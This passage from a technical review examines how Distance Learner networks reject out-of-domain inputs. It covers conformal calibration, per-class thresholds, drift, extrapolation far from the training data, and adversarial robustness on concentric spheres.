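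The argument requires the calibration examples and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The network must also be fixed before calibration. If it had trained on the calibration examples, its outputs on them would tend to be too small, which would make the tolerance too small.

The argument does not require the outputs to be accurate distances or to have a particular unit. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), the guarantee therefore comes from the calibration procedure, not from the score. By contrast, if a 1-Lipschitz network outputs at most 0 on the class manifold, each input it rejects is guaranteed to lie farther from the manifold than the tolerance.

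The calibration examples must contain the noise expected in use. On the noiseless concentric spheres, every valid input has a true distance of zero, so calibration would measure only the network's errors. The resulting tolerance would probably be far below 0.14 and would reject inputs with even slight noise.

The 5% false rejection rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result that gives the exact distribution of the rate across these sets. If the scores vary continuously, the rate for one set follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $N+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(N+1)\alpha$ rounded down.

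For 999 examples and a 5% target, $\ell=50$. The actual rate then lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 5% for almost half of them. Using the 959th smallest score instead of the 950th would keep the rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets, but would accept slightly more out-of-domain inputs.

This correction applies to a target chosen in advance. Users who want to look at the scores before choosing a tolerance can instead use an upper bound from Bates and colleagues that holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one version of the bound is about 3.8% when the estimated false rejection rate is 2.5%.

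**Many inputs at once.** Conformal methods can also express the score of an input $x$ as a *p-value*,

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: S_i\ge S(x)\}}{N+1},$$

where $S(x)$ is the smallest output for $x$ and the numerator counts calibration scores at least as large. If 20 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large, the p-value is 0.021. Rejecting inputs with a p-value of at most 0.05 gives the same decisions as the conformal tolerance for a 5% target, apart from ties.

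With p-values, a user can limit the share of mistakes among the rejected inputs, which was 89% in the example with 10,000 inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $B$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th p-value is at most $j\alpha/B$, and rejects the first $j$ inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of mistakes at or below $\alpha$, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on spacecraft data with a target of 20%. The actual share of mistakes was 18%, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

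The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 999 examples, no p-value can be below 0.001. For 10,000 inputs and a 10% target, the procedure therefore rejects either nothing or at least 100 inputs.

Conformal calibration does not limit the false acceptance rate, which depends on how well the learned distances separate valid inputs from out-of-domain ones. If the network's outputs were random numbers unrelated to the input, the rule would still reject 5% of valid inputs, but it would accept 95% of out-of-domain ones.

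Out-of-domain inputs hidden among the calibration examples usually make the tolerance larger than intended. Suppose 30 of the 999 examples are out-of-domain and have the largest scores. The 950th smallest score is then the 950th of 969 valid ones, so the false rejection rate drops to about 2%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why contamination usually has this effect. Contamination can in theory raise the false rejection rate instead, but this seems less common in practice.

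### One tolerance or one per class

A single tolerance for all classes limits only the overall rate of false rejections, so the errors can be concentrated in one class. If a class makes up 10% of the valid inputs, a 5% overall rate could mean rejecting half of that class and none of the others. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) instead sets a separate threshold for each predicted class.

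*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on microscope images of mouse liver. The network labels each pixel as healthy tissue, one of several known abnormalities, or unknown. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the pixel's features and the average for the predicted class. This distance accounts for how much the features vary in each direction.

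| Outcome | Common threshold | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known abnormality flagged as unknown | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Unknown abnormality accepted as a known one | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Unknown abnormality accepted as healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Healthy tissue flagged as abnormal | 0.32% | 0.35% |

The distances for known abnormalities were quite different from those for healthy tissue. A common threshold suited healthy tissue but rejected many known abnormalities. Separate thresholds mostly fixed this, but they accepted more unknown abnormalities and misclassified them as known classes. Graf and colleagues prefer separate thresholds because known abnormalities are likely to be more common in practice than unknown ones.

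Only part of the difference comes from using a separate threshold for each class. Graf and colleagues also tuned the share of calibration pixels each approach accepts, and chose 98.6% for the common threshold and 99.6% for the separate ones. Accepting a higher share by itself reduces false rejections and increases false acceptances.

Setting a separate tolerance for each class also leaves less calibration data for each one. If 990 examples are split evenly among ten classes, each tolerance is set using 99 examples. With a 5% target, the actual false rejection rate for a class is then between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of calibration sets, a much wider range than with 999 examples.

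Giving each class its own tolerance loosens the geometric limit, because two accepted regions stay disjoint as long as their tolerances add up to less than the gap between the classes. Across a gap of 0.3, for example, a noisy class can have a tolerance of 0.20 while its less noisy neighbour has 0.09. But a rule that picks the nearest class before checking its tolerance would then reject an input 0.12 from the less noisy class and 0.18 from the noisy one, even though the input is within the noisy class's tolerance. Dividing each distance by its class's tolerance before comparing them avoids this.

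### When the inputs change after calibration

Exchangeability fails when inputs in deployment differ from the calibration examples, for instance because of a new camera. In high codimension, even a slight change can cause many more valid inputs to be rejected. For the 50-dimensional spheres with noise of 0.005, a tolerance of 0.112 rejects 5% of valid inputs. If the noise rises by a tenth, to 0.0055, the same tolerance rejects about 89%.

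*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured a milder effect on features of images, text and documents. On average, thresholds calibrated on training data rejected 19.4% of valid test inputs instead of the intended 10%. The main cause was a change in the features' variance. Correcting only the mean did not help. Correcting both the mean and the variance removed about three quarters of the excess rejections, but only when the correction used their true values.

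Sometimes changing the tolerance can't help, because the score no longer separates in-domain from out-of-domain inputs. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that detectors built on the training distribution drop to an AUROC of around 0.5, which is chance level, when conditions such as weather or lighting change.

If the new inputs follow a different but overlapping distribution, calibration can reweight its examples to favor those that resemble the new inputs. Each example's weight is its probability density under the new distribution divided by its density under the calibration distribution. Computing the p-value then means summing weights instead of counting examples, and the new input's weight replaces the 1 in the numerator.

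Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that every kind of input seen in use must also have been possible at calibration. Thin manifolds easily break this condition. If the calibration images lie exactly on a manifold and the new images are noisy, no calibration image resembles the new ones, and the weights are undefined.

Even with some overlap, rare inputs can become impossible to reject. If 999 calibration examples each have weight 1 and a new input has weight 60, its p-value is at least 60/1,059, or 5.7%, however far it is from every class. This minimum varies by input, and *Beyond Validity* (2026) identifies it as one of the limits on detection with weighted p-values.

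Weighting past scores can also account for gradual change over time. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) sets its threshold at a weighted quantile of these scores and proves a bound on false alarms that does not require exchangeability.

Recalibrating the threshold on inputs that the rule has accepted would be a mistake, because each round keeps only 95% of what the previous round accepted, even if the input distribution stays the same. After ten rounds, the rule accepts only $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of valid inputs.

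Balachandran found a related failure in detectors that store the inputs they consider out-of-domain and compare new inputs with them. When out-of-domain inputs were few and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs were valid, and the AUROC fell by 16.3 percentage points on average.

Balachandran's alternative uses all recent inputs, without separating valid ones from out-of-domain ones. If at most a share $\pi$ of them is out-of-domain, it can set the tolerance to reject a share $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of the whole stream. Even if every rejected input were valid, this would reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the valid inputs. With a target of $\alpha = 10\%$ and up to 20% out-of-domain inputs, the rule rejects the most distant 8% of the stream, minus a small allowance for sampling error.

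The user can fix the upper limit on $\pi$ in advance or estimate it from the scores, but the estimate is reliable only under an assumption that the user cannot confirm from unlabelled data. With estimated limits, the method met the 10% target in all 1,695 tests with drift. It was cautious, rejecting 4.2% of valid inputs on average, and caught a median of 67% of the out-of-domain inputs that the ideal threshold would have caught.

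Balachandran also proves that some loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 5% of the stream is out-of-domain and has the same scores as the most distant 10% of valid inputs. That range of scores then contains $0.95\times10\%+5\%=14.5\%$ of the stream. The stream would look identical if all its inputs were valid and slightly more of them had become distant. If all inputs were valid, a rule that may reject at most 10% of valid inputs could reject only 10% of the stream. The rule can't distinguish the two cases, so the same limit applies to both, and it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the out-of-domain inputs.

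Labels from people can distinguish the two cases. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* uses these labels to adjust the threshold during deployment so that the false acceptance rate stays below a chosen limit. When the inputs change, it relies on a recent window of labels. *ASAT* (2025) updates both the score and the threshold. Its guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the distribution of out-of-domain inputs stays the same. It leaves changes such as added noise or lower resolution to future work.

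## What the learned distance does far from the training points

A Distance Learner is trained only on points in thin bands around the class manifolds, but most inputs it should reject lie outside those bands. Chetan and Kwatra report that the network still learns "a smoothly increasing function even in the far regions". They suggest that giving the other class's points the far label encourages high outputs far outside a class's own band.

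### The plots behind the claim

The evidence consists of plots, with no measured errors. Most are heatmaps of the predicted distance to one of the two classes over a two-dimensional slice of the input space, which in some cases has 500 dimensions. The main heatmaps leave out points with predicted distances above 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the dataset, and an appendix shows those points.

Another plot shows the models' decisions, rather than distances, over a much larger area for one-dimensional Swiss rolls in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$. The Distance Learner rejected the distant points in this area, while the Standard Classifier assigned them to a class with nearly 100% confidence.

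This is evidence of extrapolation within the plotted plane, because the plotted area contained almost no training points away from the two curves. A one-dimensional roll lies in a single plane, so a slice that shows the whole roll must be that plane. A step of 0.4 in a random direction normal to the roll moves a point only about $0.4/\sqrt{499}\approx0.018$ within that plane.

But the plane contains few of the directions that matter. A random direction in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$ has on average 2/500 of its squared length in a given plane, so random noise leaves the plane at an angle of about 86°.

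A network could fail in many directions without the failure appearing in a slice. Suppose it wrongly accepted distant inputs in every direction $v$ whose cosine with some fixed direction $w$ exceeds 0.1. These directions form a wide cone that contains about 1.3% of all directions in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$. A plane through the cone's tip enters the cone only if the projection of $w$ onto the plane is longer than 0.1. A randomly oriented plane meets this condition with probability $0.99^{249}\approx8\%$, so the failure would not appear in 92% of slices.

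Chetan and Kwatra limited the plots to manifolds of one and two dimensions, so there are none for the 50-dimensional spheres.

### The output along a ray

Let $x_0+tv$ be a ray from any point $x_0$ in a direction $v$ of length 1. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network up to the final sigmoid is affine (linear plus a constant) along any stretch of the ray where no neuron switches between the two. Batch normalisation doesn't change this, because after training it applies a fixed scale and shift.

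Each pattern of active neurons holds on a convex region, and there are finitely many patterns. A convex region meets the ray in at most one interval. Since finitely many intervals cover the whole ray, one of them must go on forever. Hein and colleagues prove this as a lemma about rays from the origin. Beyond some $t$, the value that enters the sigmoid for class $c$ is therefore

$$z_c(x_0+tv)=a_c+b_c\,t,$$

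with $a_c$ and $b_c$ constant for that ray. The predicted distance then has three possible limits:

- If $b_c>0$, it tends to 1.
- If $b_c<0$, it tends to 0.
- If $b_c=0$, it stays at $1/(1+e^{-a_c})$, which may be above or below the tolerance.

With a negative slope, the network accepts inputs that are arbitrarily far away. For example, if $z_c=4-0.5t$, the predicted distance is 0.98 at $t=0$, falls below a tolerance of 0.14 at $t\approx11.6$, and reaches 0.0025 at $t=20$. The network would place that last input closer to the class than most of its off-manifold training points.

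The network accepts a distant input if even one class has a negative slope in that direction, so the risk grows with the number of classes. If each class had a negative slope in 1% of directions, independently of the others, the network would accept distant inputs in about 2% of directions with two classes, 10% with ten, and almost all with a thousand.

The slope is easy to compute. Dividing a layer's input by $t$ makes its constant terms negligible as $t$ grows, so

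$$b_c(v)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{z_c(x_0+tv)}{t}=z_c^{0}(v),$$

where $z_c^{0}$ is the same network with every bias and every batch-normalisation shift set to zero. One evaluation of this stripped network at $v$ shows where the output ends up on all rays in that direction, whatever their starting point.

An ordinary softmax classifier does worse. Its confidence depends on the differences between the class scores, so far from the training points it becomes nearly certain of the class with the largest slope, even if the slopes are nearly equal. Slopes of 0.30 and 0.29 produce a score difference of 10 at $t=1{,}000$, which gives a confidence of 99.995%. The theorem of Hein and colleagues requires only that no two classes have identical weights in any linear region. They point out that neither rescaling the scores before the softmax nor adding a reject option based on confidence solves the problem.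 For the Distance Learner, the sign of each slope matters instead. It avoids the near-certain failure of the softmax, but nothing guarantees that all its slopes are positive.

These limits matter less if the inputs are bounded. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But a bounded region can still be large in high dimensions. A random point in the unit hypercube in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$ is typically about 6.5 from its centre, and the cube's diagonal is about 22.4. That is long enough for the output in the example above to fall below the tolerance.

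### The true distance along the same ray

The true distance to a bounded manifold always ends up rising with slope 1. Let the manifold $M$ lie within a distance $R$ of the origin. By the triangle inequality,

$$t-R\le d(tv,M)\le t+R,$$

so $d(tv,M)/t$ tends to 1. The slope itself also tends to 1. Wherever the gradient exists, it points directly away from the nearest point of $M$, and the slope along the ray is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and $v$. The sine of that angle is at most $R/t$, so the slope is at least $\sqrt{1-R^2/t^2}$. At $t=10R$ it is already above 0.99.

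The exact sphere formula makes this concrete. For a ray from the common centre of the spheres, let $\kappa=\|Pv\|$ be the length of the part of $v$ that lies in the spheres' own subspace. The distance to the sphere of radius $r$ is then

$$d=\sqrt{t^2-2r\kappa t+r^2}\approx t-r\kappa\quad\text{for large }t.$$

For a typical random direction and 50-dimensional spheres in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$, $\kappa\approx\sqrt{51/500}\approx0.319$:

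| $t$ | Distance to inner sphere | Slope | Distance to outer sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.32 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.87 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 4.78 | 0.98 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 9.73 | 0.995 | 9.66 |
| 100 | 99.69 | 1.000 | 99.59 |

A Distance Learner cannot reproduce these numbers because its outputs stay below 1. If we remove the sigmoid and use $z_c$ as the predicted distance, the network can match the true distance far away only if $b_c(v)=1$ for every class and every direction. That is, it must compute the length $\|v\|$ of its input.

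A ReLU network cannot do this exactly in two or more dimensions, because its surfaces of equal output have flat faces and a sphere has none. But it can come close. A single layer of 512 neurons with random normal weights, whose outputs are added with equal weight, computes a multiple of $\|v\|$ with a typical error of about 6.5%. At a distance of 100, the prediction would be off by about 6.5, which is harmless for rejection. The network therefore has enough capacity, but training has to find such a function from data that lie close to the manifolds, which is difficult.

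### Whether training produces a positive slope

The bands give some reason for optimism. To predict the distance to its own class correctly, $z_c$ must rise with slope $1/(d(1-d))$, which is 8.3 at a distance of 0.14. If $z_c$ continued in a straight line beyond that point, the output would be 0.38 at a true distance of 0.3, 0.76 at 0.5 and 0.995 at 1.0. These outputs increase smoothly and lead to the right decision, although they are not accurate distances.

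Research on extrapolation partly supports this picture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on simple functions and found that outside the range of the training data, the outputs became linear almost immediately along rays from the origin. Straight lines fitted to these outputs had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This held across various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

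They also prove that the slope along each ray approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and squared loss in the *neural tangent kernel regime*, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains in infinitesimal steps. In that limit, training is equivalent to kernel regression, which is well understood. The theorem does not cover the Distance Learner, which also uses squared loss but has four hidden layers of finite width on each path, batch normalisation and a sigmoid output.

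Far from the training points, the learned distance can grow linearly and still have the wrong slope. The networks of Xu and colleagues failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they did extrapolate the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates) when the training settings were suitable. This is encouraging because the L1 norm is a kind of distance from the origin and, like Euclidean distance, it grows linearly along each ray from the origin.

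Xu and colleagues prove correct extrapolation only for linear targets, and only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. More precisely, the region the data come from must contain a connected set that every ray from the origin meets. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the training data had one constant input coordinate or had some coordinates with only one sign.

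The distance to a sphere is a nonlinear target, and the sphere data do not cover every direction either. Seen from the centre of the spheres, a point 0.14 off the inner sphere is at most about 8° from the spheres' 51-dimensional subspace. A random direction is typically 71° from that subspace, so it is typically at least 63° from the nearest training point.

The slope at the edge of the band may also change farther out. A step of 0.14 is short compared with the spheres, so more neurons may switch on or off beyond the band, and each switch changes the slope. The positive slope at the edge determines the limit only if no later switch makes the slope negative.

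*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) states two conditions for a ReLU network to extrapolate a function exactly. The function must consist of affine pieces, and every corner between the pieces must lie inside the training region. The distance to the point 0 on a line, $|x|$, meets both conditions if the training interval contains 0, and a ReLU network extrapolates it with almost no error. The distance to a circle or sphere fails the first condition. However, a rejection rule doesn't need exact extrapolation, because a slope of 0.5 instead of 1 would still lead to the right decision far from the training points.

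Rocha and colleagues also compared activation functions by training networks with one hidden layer on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the output with ReLU roughly followed the tangent at the edge, while the output with sigmoid levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single GELU neuron is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, so GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, might seem to combine the two behaviours.

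The GELU network grew without limit on both sides because it combined neurons that pointed in opposite directions. Its outputs were about 1,100 to 1,200 at inputs of −200 and 200, where the correct value was 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of different sizes, 14 behaved this way. Replacing ReLU with GELU in a Distance Learner would therefore not remove the risk of a negative slope.

In the same paper, Rocha and colleagues criticise the idea of rejecting distant inputs. They used the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, with training points at radii from 1 to 2.2 and test points at radii from 2.2 to 4. The function is periodic, and 56.3% of the test points fall in the part of the period that the training data covered, so a method that had found the formula could answer them. These points were on average farther from the training data than the other test points (1.16 compared with 0.82), so a rule based on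 distance tends to reject them first.

But an ensemble of six neural networks was about equally wrong on both groups, with errors of 4.43 and 4.21, so rejecting all the distant points would have been right for those networks. The objection applies to systems that have found the exact law behind the data, and a Distance Learner does not try to find it.

### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a neural network's predictions often move towards a fixed value as its inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. They observed this on eight datasets of images and text, with several architectures and three loss functions, including mean squared error.

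They trace the effect to the network's inner layers. Training inputs produce features that line up with the directions the next layer's weights respond to most. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the biases increasingly determine the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

For a Distance Learner, we can calculate that constant. With squared error it is the average target. Let $p_c$ be the share of training points that belong to class $c$, $\bar\delta$ their average distance label and $H$ the far label. The constant is

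$$p_c\,\bar\delta+(1-p_c)\,H.$$

The 50-dimensional spheres have six million off-manifold points with an average label of 0.07 and half a million points with label 0, so $\bar\delta\approx0.065$. With a far label of 1.0, the constant is about 0.53 for two equally large classes and about 0.91 for ten. Both are well above a tolerance of 0.14, so a network that reverts to its constant rejects the input. This is an important benefit of the far label, although the label also distorts the learned distances.

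Rejection is not guaranteed in every setting. With a far label of 0.20 and two classes, the constant is 0.13, and the network would accept every input on which it reverts to the constant. A network for a single class has no far labels, so its constant is 0.065, and it would accept these inputs too. With a far label of 1.0, the network would still accept them for any class that makes up more than about 92% of the training points.

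Kang and colleagues show a similar dependence on the training targets. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network to predict the reward for naming each class (1 if correct, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (0). The optimal constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. As they added more noise to the images, the network abstained more often. In their wider comparison, an ordinary classifier with the same rewards almost never abstained.

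Reversion to a constant is compatible with unlimited growth along a ray, because Kang and colleagues tested high-dimensional inputs such as rotated, noisy or stylised images, not inputs scaled up without limit. Poor alignment with the weights may make the slope small, but any nonzero slope dominates far enough along the ray. Reversion is therefore more relevant to ordinary unfamiliar images, and the ray argument to inputs with extreme values.

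Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and say they cannot yet specify exactly when reversion occurs. They did not test a Distance Learner, so it is uncertain whether its outputs revert to 0.53.

### Ways to keep distant inputs rejected

**Random far points.** The most direct remedy is to train on points from the rest of the input space. A random point in a large box almost never lies near a thin manifold, so it can be labeled far from every class without finding its true distance.

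Artificial training points close to the data are not enough to prevent high confidence far from it. Vernekar and colleagues trained a ReLU classifier on two classes in the plane, with low confidence as the target on artificial points just outside the classes. It was still highly confident on many points further away. The same method worked when the artificial points covered the whole test area, a 100-by-100 square, but they note that no finite sample can cover an unbounded space this way.

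If the output has no sigmoid, a constant far label trains the network towards a slope of zero, so a small error can make the slope negative beyond the sampled region. Using true distances as labels trains it towards a slope of 1, so the error would have to be much larger to make the slope negative. With a sigmoid, the far label of 1.0 keeps pushing $z_c$ upwards, which makes a negative slope less likely.

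Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the classifier to be uncertain on them. The resulting networks could still be highly confident on images very close to the noise. A stronger version of the method therefore searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and trains on that point. For a Distance Learner, the corresponding search would look for the point with the lowest predicted distance.

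**An extra class that wins far away.** Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an out-of-domain class to a softmax classifier. The scores of the ordinary classes are linear in the features $G(x)$ that the last hidden layer computes. The score of the extra class uses their squares:

$$z_{\text{extra}}(x)=w^\top G(x)^2+b,$$

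where the square applies to each feature separately and all the weights in $w$ are positive. If the features grow along a ray, their squares eventually outgrow any linear score. Rashid and colleagues prove that the confidence in an ordinary class can then never tend to 100%. For ReLU networks, they prove under a mild condition that the extra class wins in almost every direction.

The guarantee does not specify the distance at which the extra class starts to score highest. If an ordinary class's score grows like $5t$ and the extra class's score grows like $0.01t^2$, the extra class scores higher only beyond $t=500$. For inputs closer than that, the method relies on training with a separate set of out-of-domain examples.

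The same idea should also work for distances. Adding $w_c^\top G(x)^2$ with positive weights to $z_c$ would make the predicted distance tend to 1 on every ray along which the features grow. On a ray where the features stay constant, this term would add only a fixed amount to $z_c$, which might not raise the predicted distance above the tolerance.

Another approach is to stop the outputs from growing by using layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input so that they stay bounded however large the input is. Rashid and colleagues point out that batch normalisation does not have this effect, because its scale comes from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) studies how a single layer normalisation stabilises extrapolation.

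If the first layer applies layer normalisation, its output far along a ray depends almost entirely on the ray's direction $v$. The predicted distance therefore settles at a constant for that direction, which may be 0.9 or 0.05. This prevents a slow drift towards 0, but training still has to make the constants large so that the model rejects distant inputs.

**Limits on the slope.** A 1-Lipschitz network cannot overestimate the distance if its output is at most 0 on the manifold, but it can underestimate it at any range. The constraint does make errors develop slowly. If the output at some input is 10, every input within 9.86 of it has an output above 0.14. The networks of Béthune and colleagues also learn from negative examples that push the output up, but their theorem determines the output only where such examples occur. Outside the box that the examples come from, the output can again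 fall as the distance grows.

**Output layers based on distance.** Hein and colleagues prove that a different kind of network becomes uncertain far from its training examples $x_l$. It computes each class score as a sum of bumps,

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from all examples, every bump is close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal. If there are ten classes, $\gamma=1$, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 10 in total, their bound puts the confidence in each class between 9% and 11% for any input more than 2.16 from every example.

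For a distance output, we could subtract such bumps from the far label, so that the prediction returns to $H$ far from the data. The bumps would have to be wide enough to overlap between examples. On the 50-dimensional spheres, a new valid point is typically about 0.9 from its nearest example, and it would be hard to resolve a tolerance of 0.14 with bumps that wide.

A cheaper safeguard needs no training. If the class manifold lies within a distance $R_c$ of a point $\mu_c$, the triangle inequality gives $d(x,M_c)\ge\|x-\mu_c\|-R_c$. We can therefore replace the output of a network that predicts distances in the input's own units by

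$$\tilde f_c(x)=\max\bigl(f_c(x),\;\|x-\mu_c\|-R_c\bigr).$$

The new term never exceeds the true distance, so it cannot cause an input within the tolerance of the manifold to be rejected. It guarantees that every input more than $R_c+tol$ from $\mu_c$ is rejected, whatever the network outputs. For the inner sphere, that is every input more than 1.14 from the centre.

In practice, $R_c$ would have to come from the training examples, with some allowance for valid inputs that lie further out. The term has no effect inside the ball, although an exact rule would reject most points there too. Unrelated images often fall inside the ball because their pixel values have the same range as those of the training images. The term therefore removes the failure at infinity, but rejecting these more common cases still depends on the network.

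**Agreement between networks.** Training several networks and rejecting inputs on which they disagree is a less reliable remedy. In another experiment by Rocha and colleagues, an ensemble trained on the function $1/r^2$ had an average error of 2.42 at radii outside the training range, but the disagreement between its members was only 0.09 times the error. They attribute this to all the members continuing in much the same straight line. Several Distance Learners could likewise agree on a distance that is far too small.

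### Measuring the output along random rays

Chetan and Kwatra did not compare predicted and exact distances outside the bands, although the sphere datasets make this easy. With their public code, anyone could train the network again and extend the test as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random directions in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$ from a standard normal distribution and scale them to length 1.
2. Follow each direction from the centre of the spheres to a distance of, say, 100, and apply the same shift and rescaling to these points as to the training data.
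3. Compare both outputs at each point with the exact distances from the sphere formula, in the network's units of length. Since the sigmoid limits the outputs, the exact distances should be capped at 1.
4. Record the share of rays on which the network accepts any point, and the distance at which it first does so.
5. Evaluate the stripped network on each direction to find the sign of the final slope for each class.

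A typical ray of this kind stays at least 0.95 from the inner sphere and 1.23 from the outer one. A rule that used the exact distances with a tolerance of 0.14 would therefore reject every point on the ray, so accepting any of them would be an error.

If the network made no errors on 1,000 random rays, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of directions contain an error. The cone in the earlier example, which 92% of slices would miss, contains 1.3% of directions, so about 240 random rays would have a 95% chance of hitting it.

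The test should also include rays that start on a manifold and run in normal directions. The bands cover the first 0.14 of each such ray, so these rays would show whether the output keeps rising beyond the last training points. A third group of rays could run within the spheres' subspace and cross both spheres, where the network has to switch from rejection to acceptance and back. Training constrains the output least for inputs far from the data, so the result may depend on the random starting weights. Repeating the test on the three training runs would show how much.

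## Resistance to adversarial inputs

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has changed slightly, in a chosen direction, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Random tests rarely find such directions. For the 50-dimensional spheres in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$, a random step of length 0.16 hardly moves a point towards the other sphere, but a step of the same length straight towards it passes the midpoint between the classes.

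Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial inputs in terms of codimension. A classifier can separate the class manifolds correctly and still misclassify points just off them, and when the codimension is high, there are many directions off a manifold. A Distance Learner trains on points just off the manifolds, so it should be harder to fool this way.

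### What an exact distance would achieve

Suppose an attacker changes a point on the inner sphere (radius 1.0) by a length of at most $\epsilon$. Because exact distances are 1-Lipschitz, the changed point is at most $\epsilon$ from the inner sphere and at least $0.3-\epsilon$ from the outer one (radius 1.3). With a tolerance of 0.14, this gives three ranges:

- **Up to 0.14**, the point stays within the tolerance of the inner sphere and at least 0.16 from the outer one, so the answer is always correct.
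- **Between 0.14 and 0.16**, the rule may reject the point, but it cannot assign it to the outer class, which is still more than 0.14 away.
- **From 0.16**, the answer can be wrong. A point moved straight outwards to radius 1.16 is 0.14 from the outer sphere and 0.16 from the inner one.

The same holds for points that start on the outer sphere. In general, if the gap between the classes is $g$ and the tolerance $tol$ is below $g/2$, the rule is always correct for changes up to $tol$ and can be wrong only for changes of at least $g-tol$. A tolerance of 0.05 would prevent wrong answers for all changes shorter than 0.25, but an attacker could get a valid input rejected with a change just over 0.05. Without a reject option, the nearest-class rule is correct for changes up to 0.15 and can be wrong beyond that.

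No classifier can do much better on these spheres. Each point $p$ on the inner sphere has a partner $1.3p$ on the outer one, and moving each by 0.15 brings both to the same midpoint. A classifier assigns only one label to that midpoint, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. True accuracy under attack is therefore at most 50% at any attack radius of 0.15 or more.

### The study behind the sphere dataset

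Gilmer and colleagues created the concentric spheres to find out why accurate classifiers have adversarial inputs. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from spheres of codimension 1 in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$. Their attack moved each point only along its own sphere, so the point stayed in its class.

The network made no errors on random test points, but the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

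They also proved that some of this closeness is unavoidable. If a model classifies a share $p\ge0.5$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $n$ is the dimension of the space around the sphere. With $n=500$, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10 on average, and an error rate of one in ten million within about 0.23. The bound holds for any model, because in high dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that covers even a small share of it.

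The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors on the sphere, such as one using exact distances. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that features built from distances between points give a near-perfect classifier on this dataset, even under attack. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a random point on the inner sphere and one on the outer sphere are about 1.64 apart. Moving a point by 0.1 changes each distance by at most 0.1, so most of the distances still indicate the right class.

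*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere.

The bound is also much weaker on Chetan and Kwatra's version of the dataset. Their 50-dimensional spheres lie in a 51-dimensional subspace, so $n$ in the formula is 51 rather than 500. An error rate of one in ten million then allows an average distance of about 0.7. Gilmer and colleagues likewise found no errors on the spheres when they trained networks in fewer than 100 dimensions. The main danger for the Distance Learner therefore comes from perturbations off the spheres, in the 450 normal directions.

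Another of their experiments points to a risk for any method that minimises an average loss, as the Distance Learner does. They started a simple network from weights that classified every point of both spheres correctly, then continued training it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps adversarial inputs had appeared.

### The Distance Learner under attack

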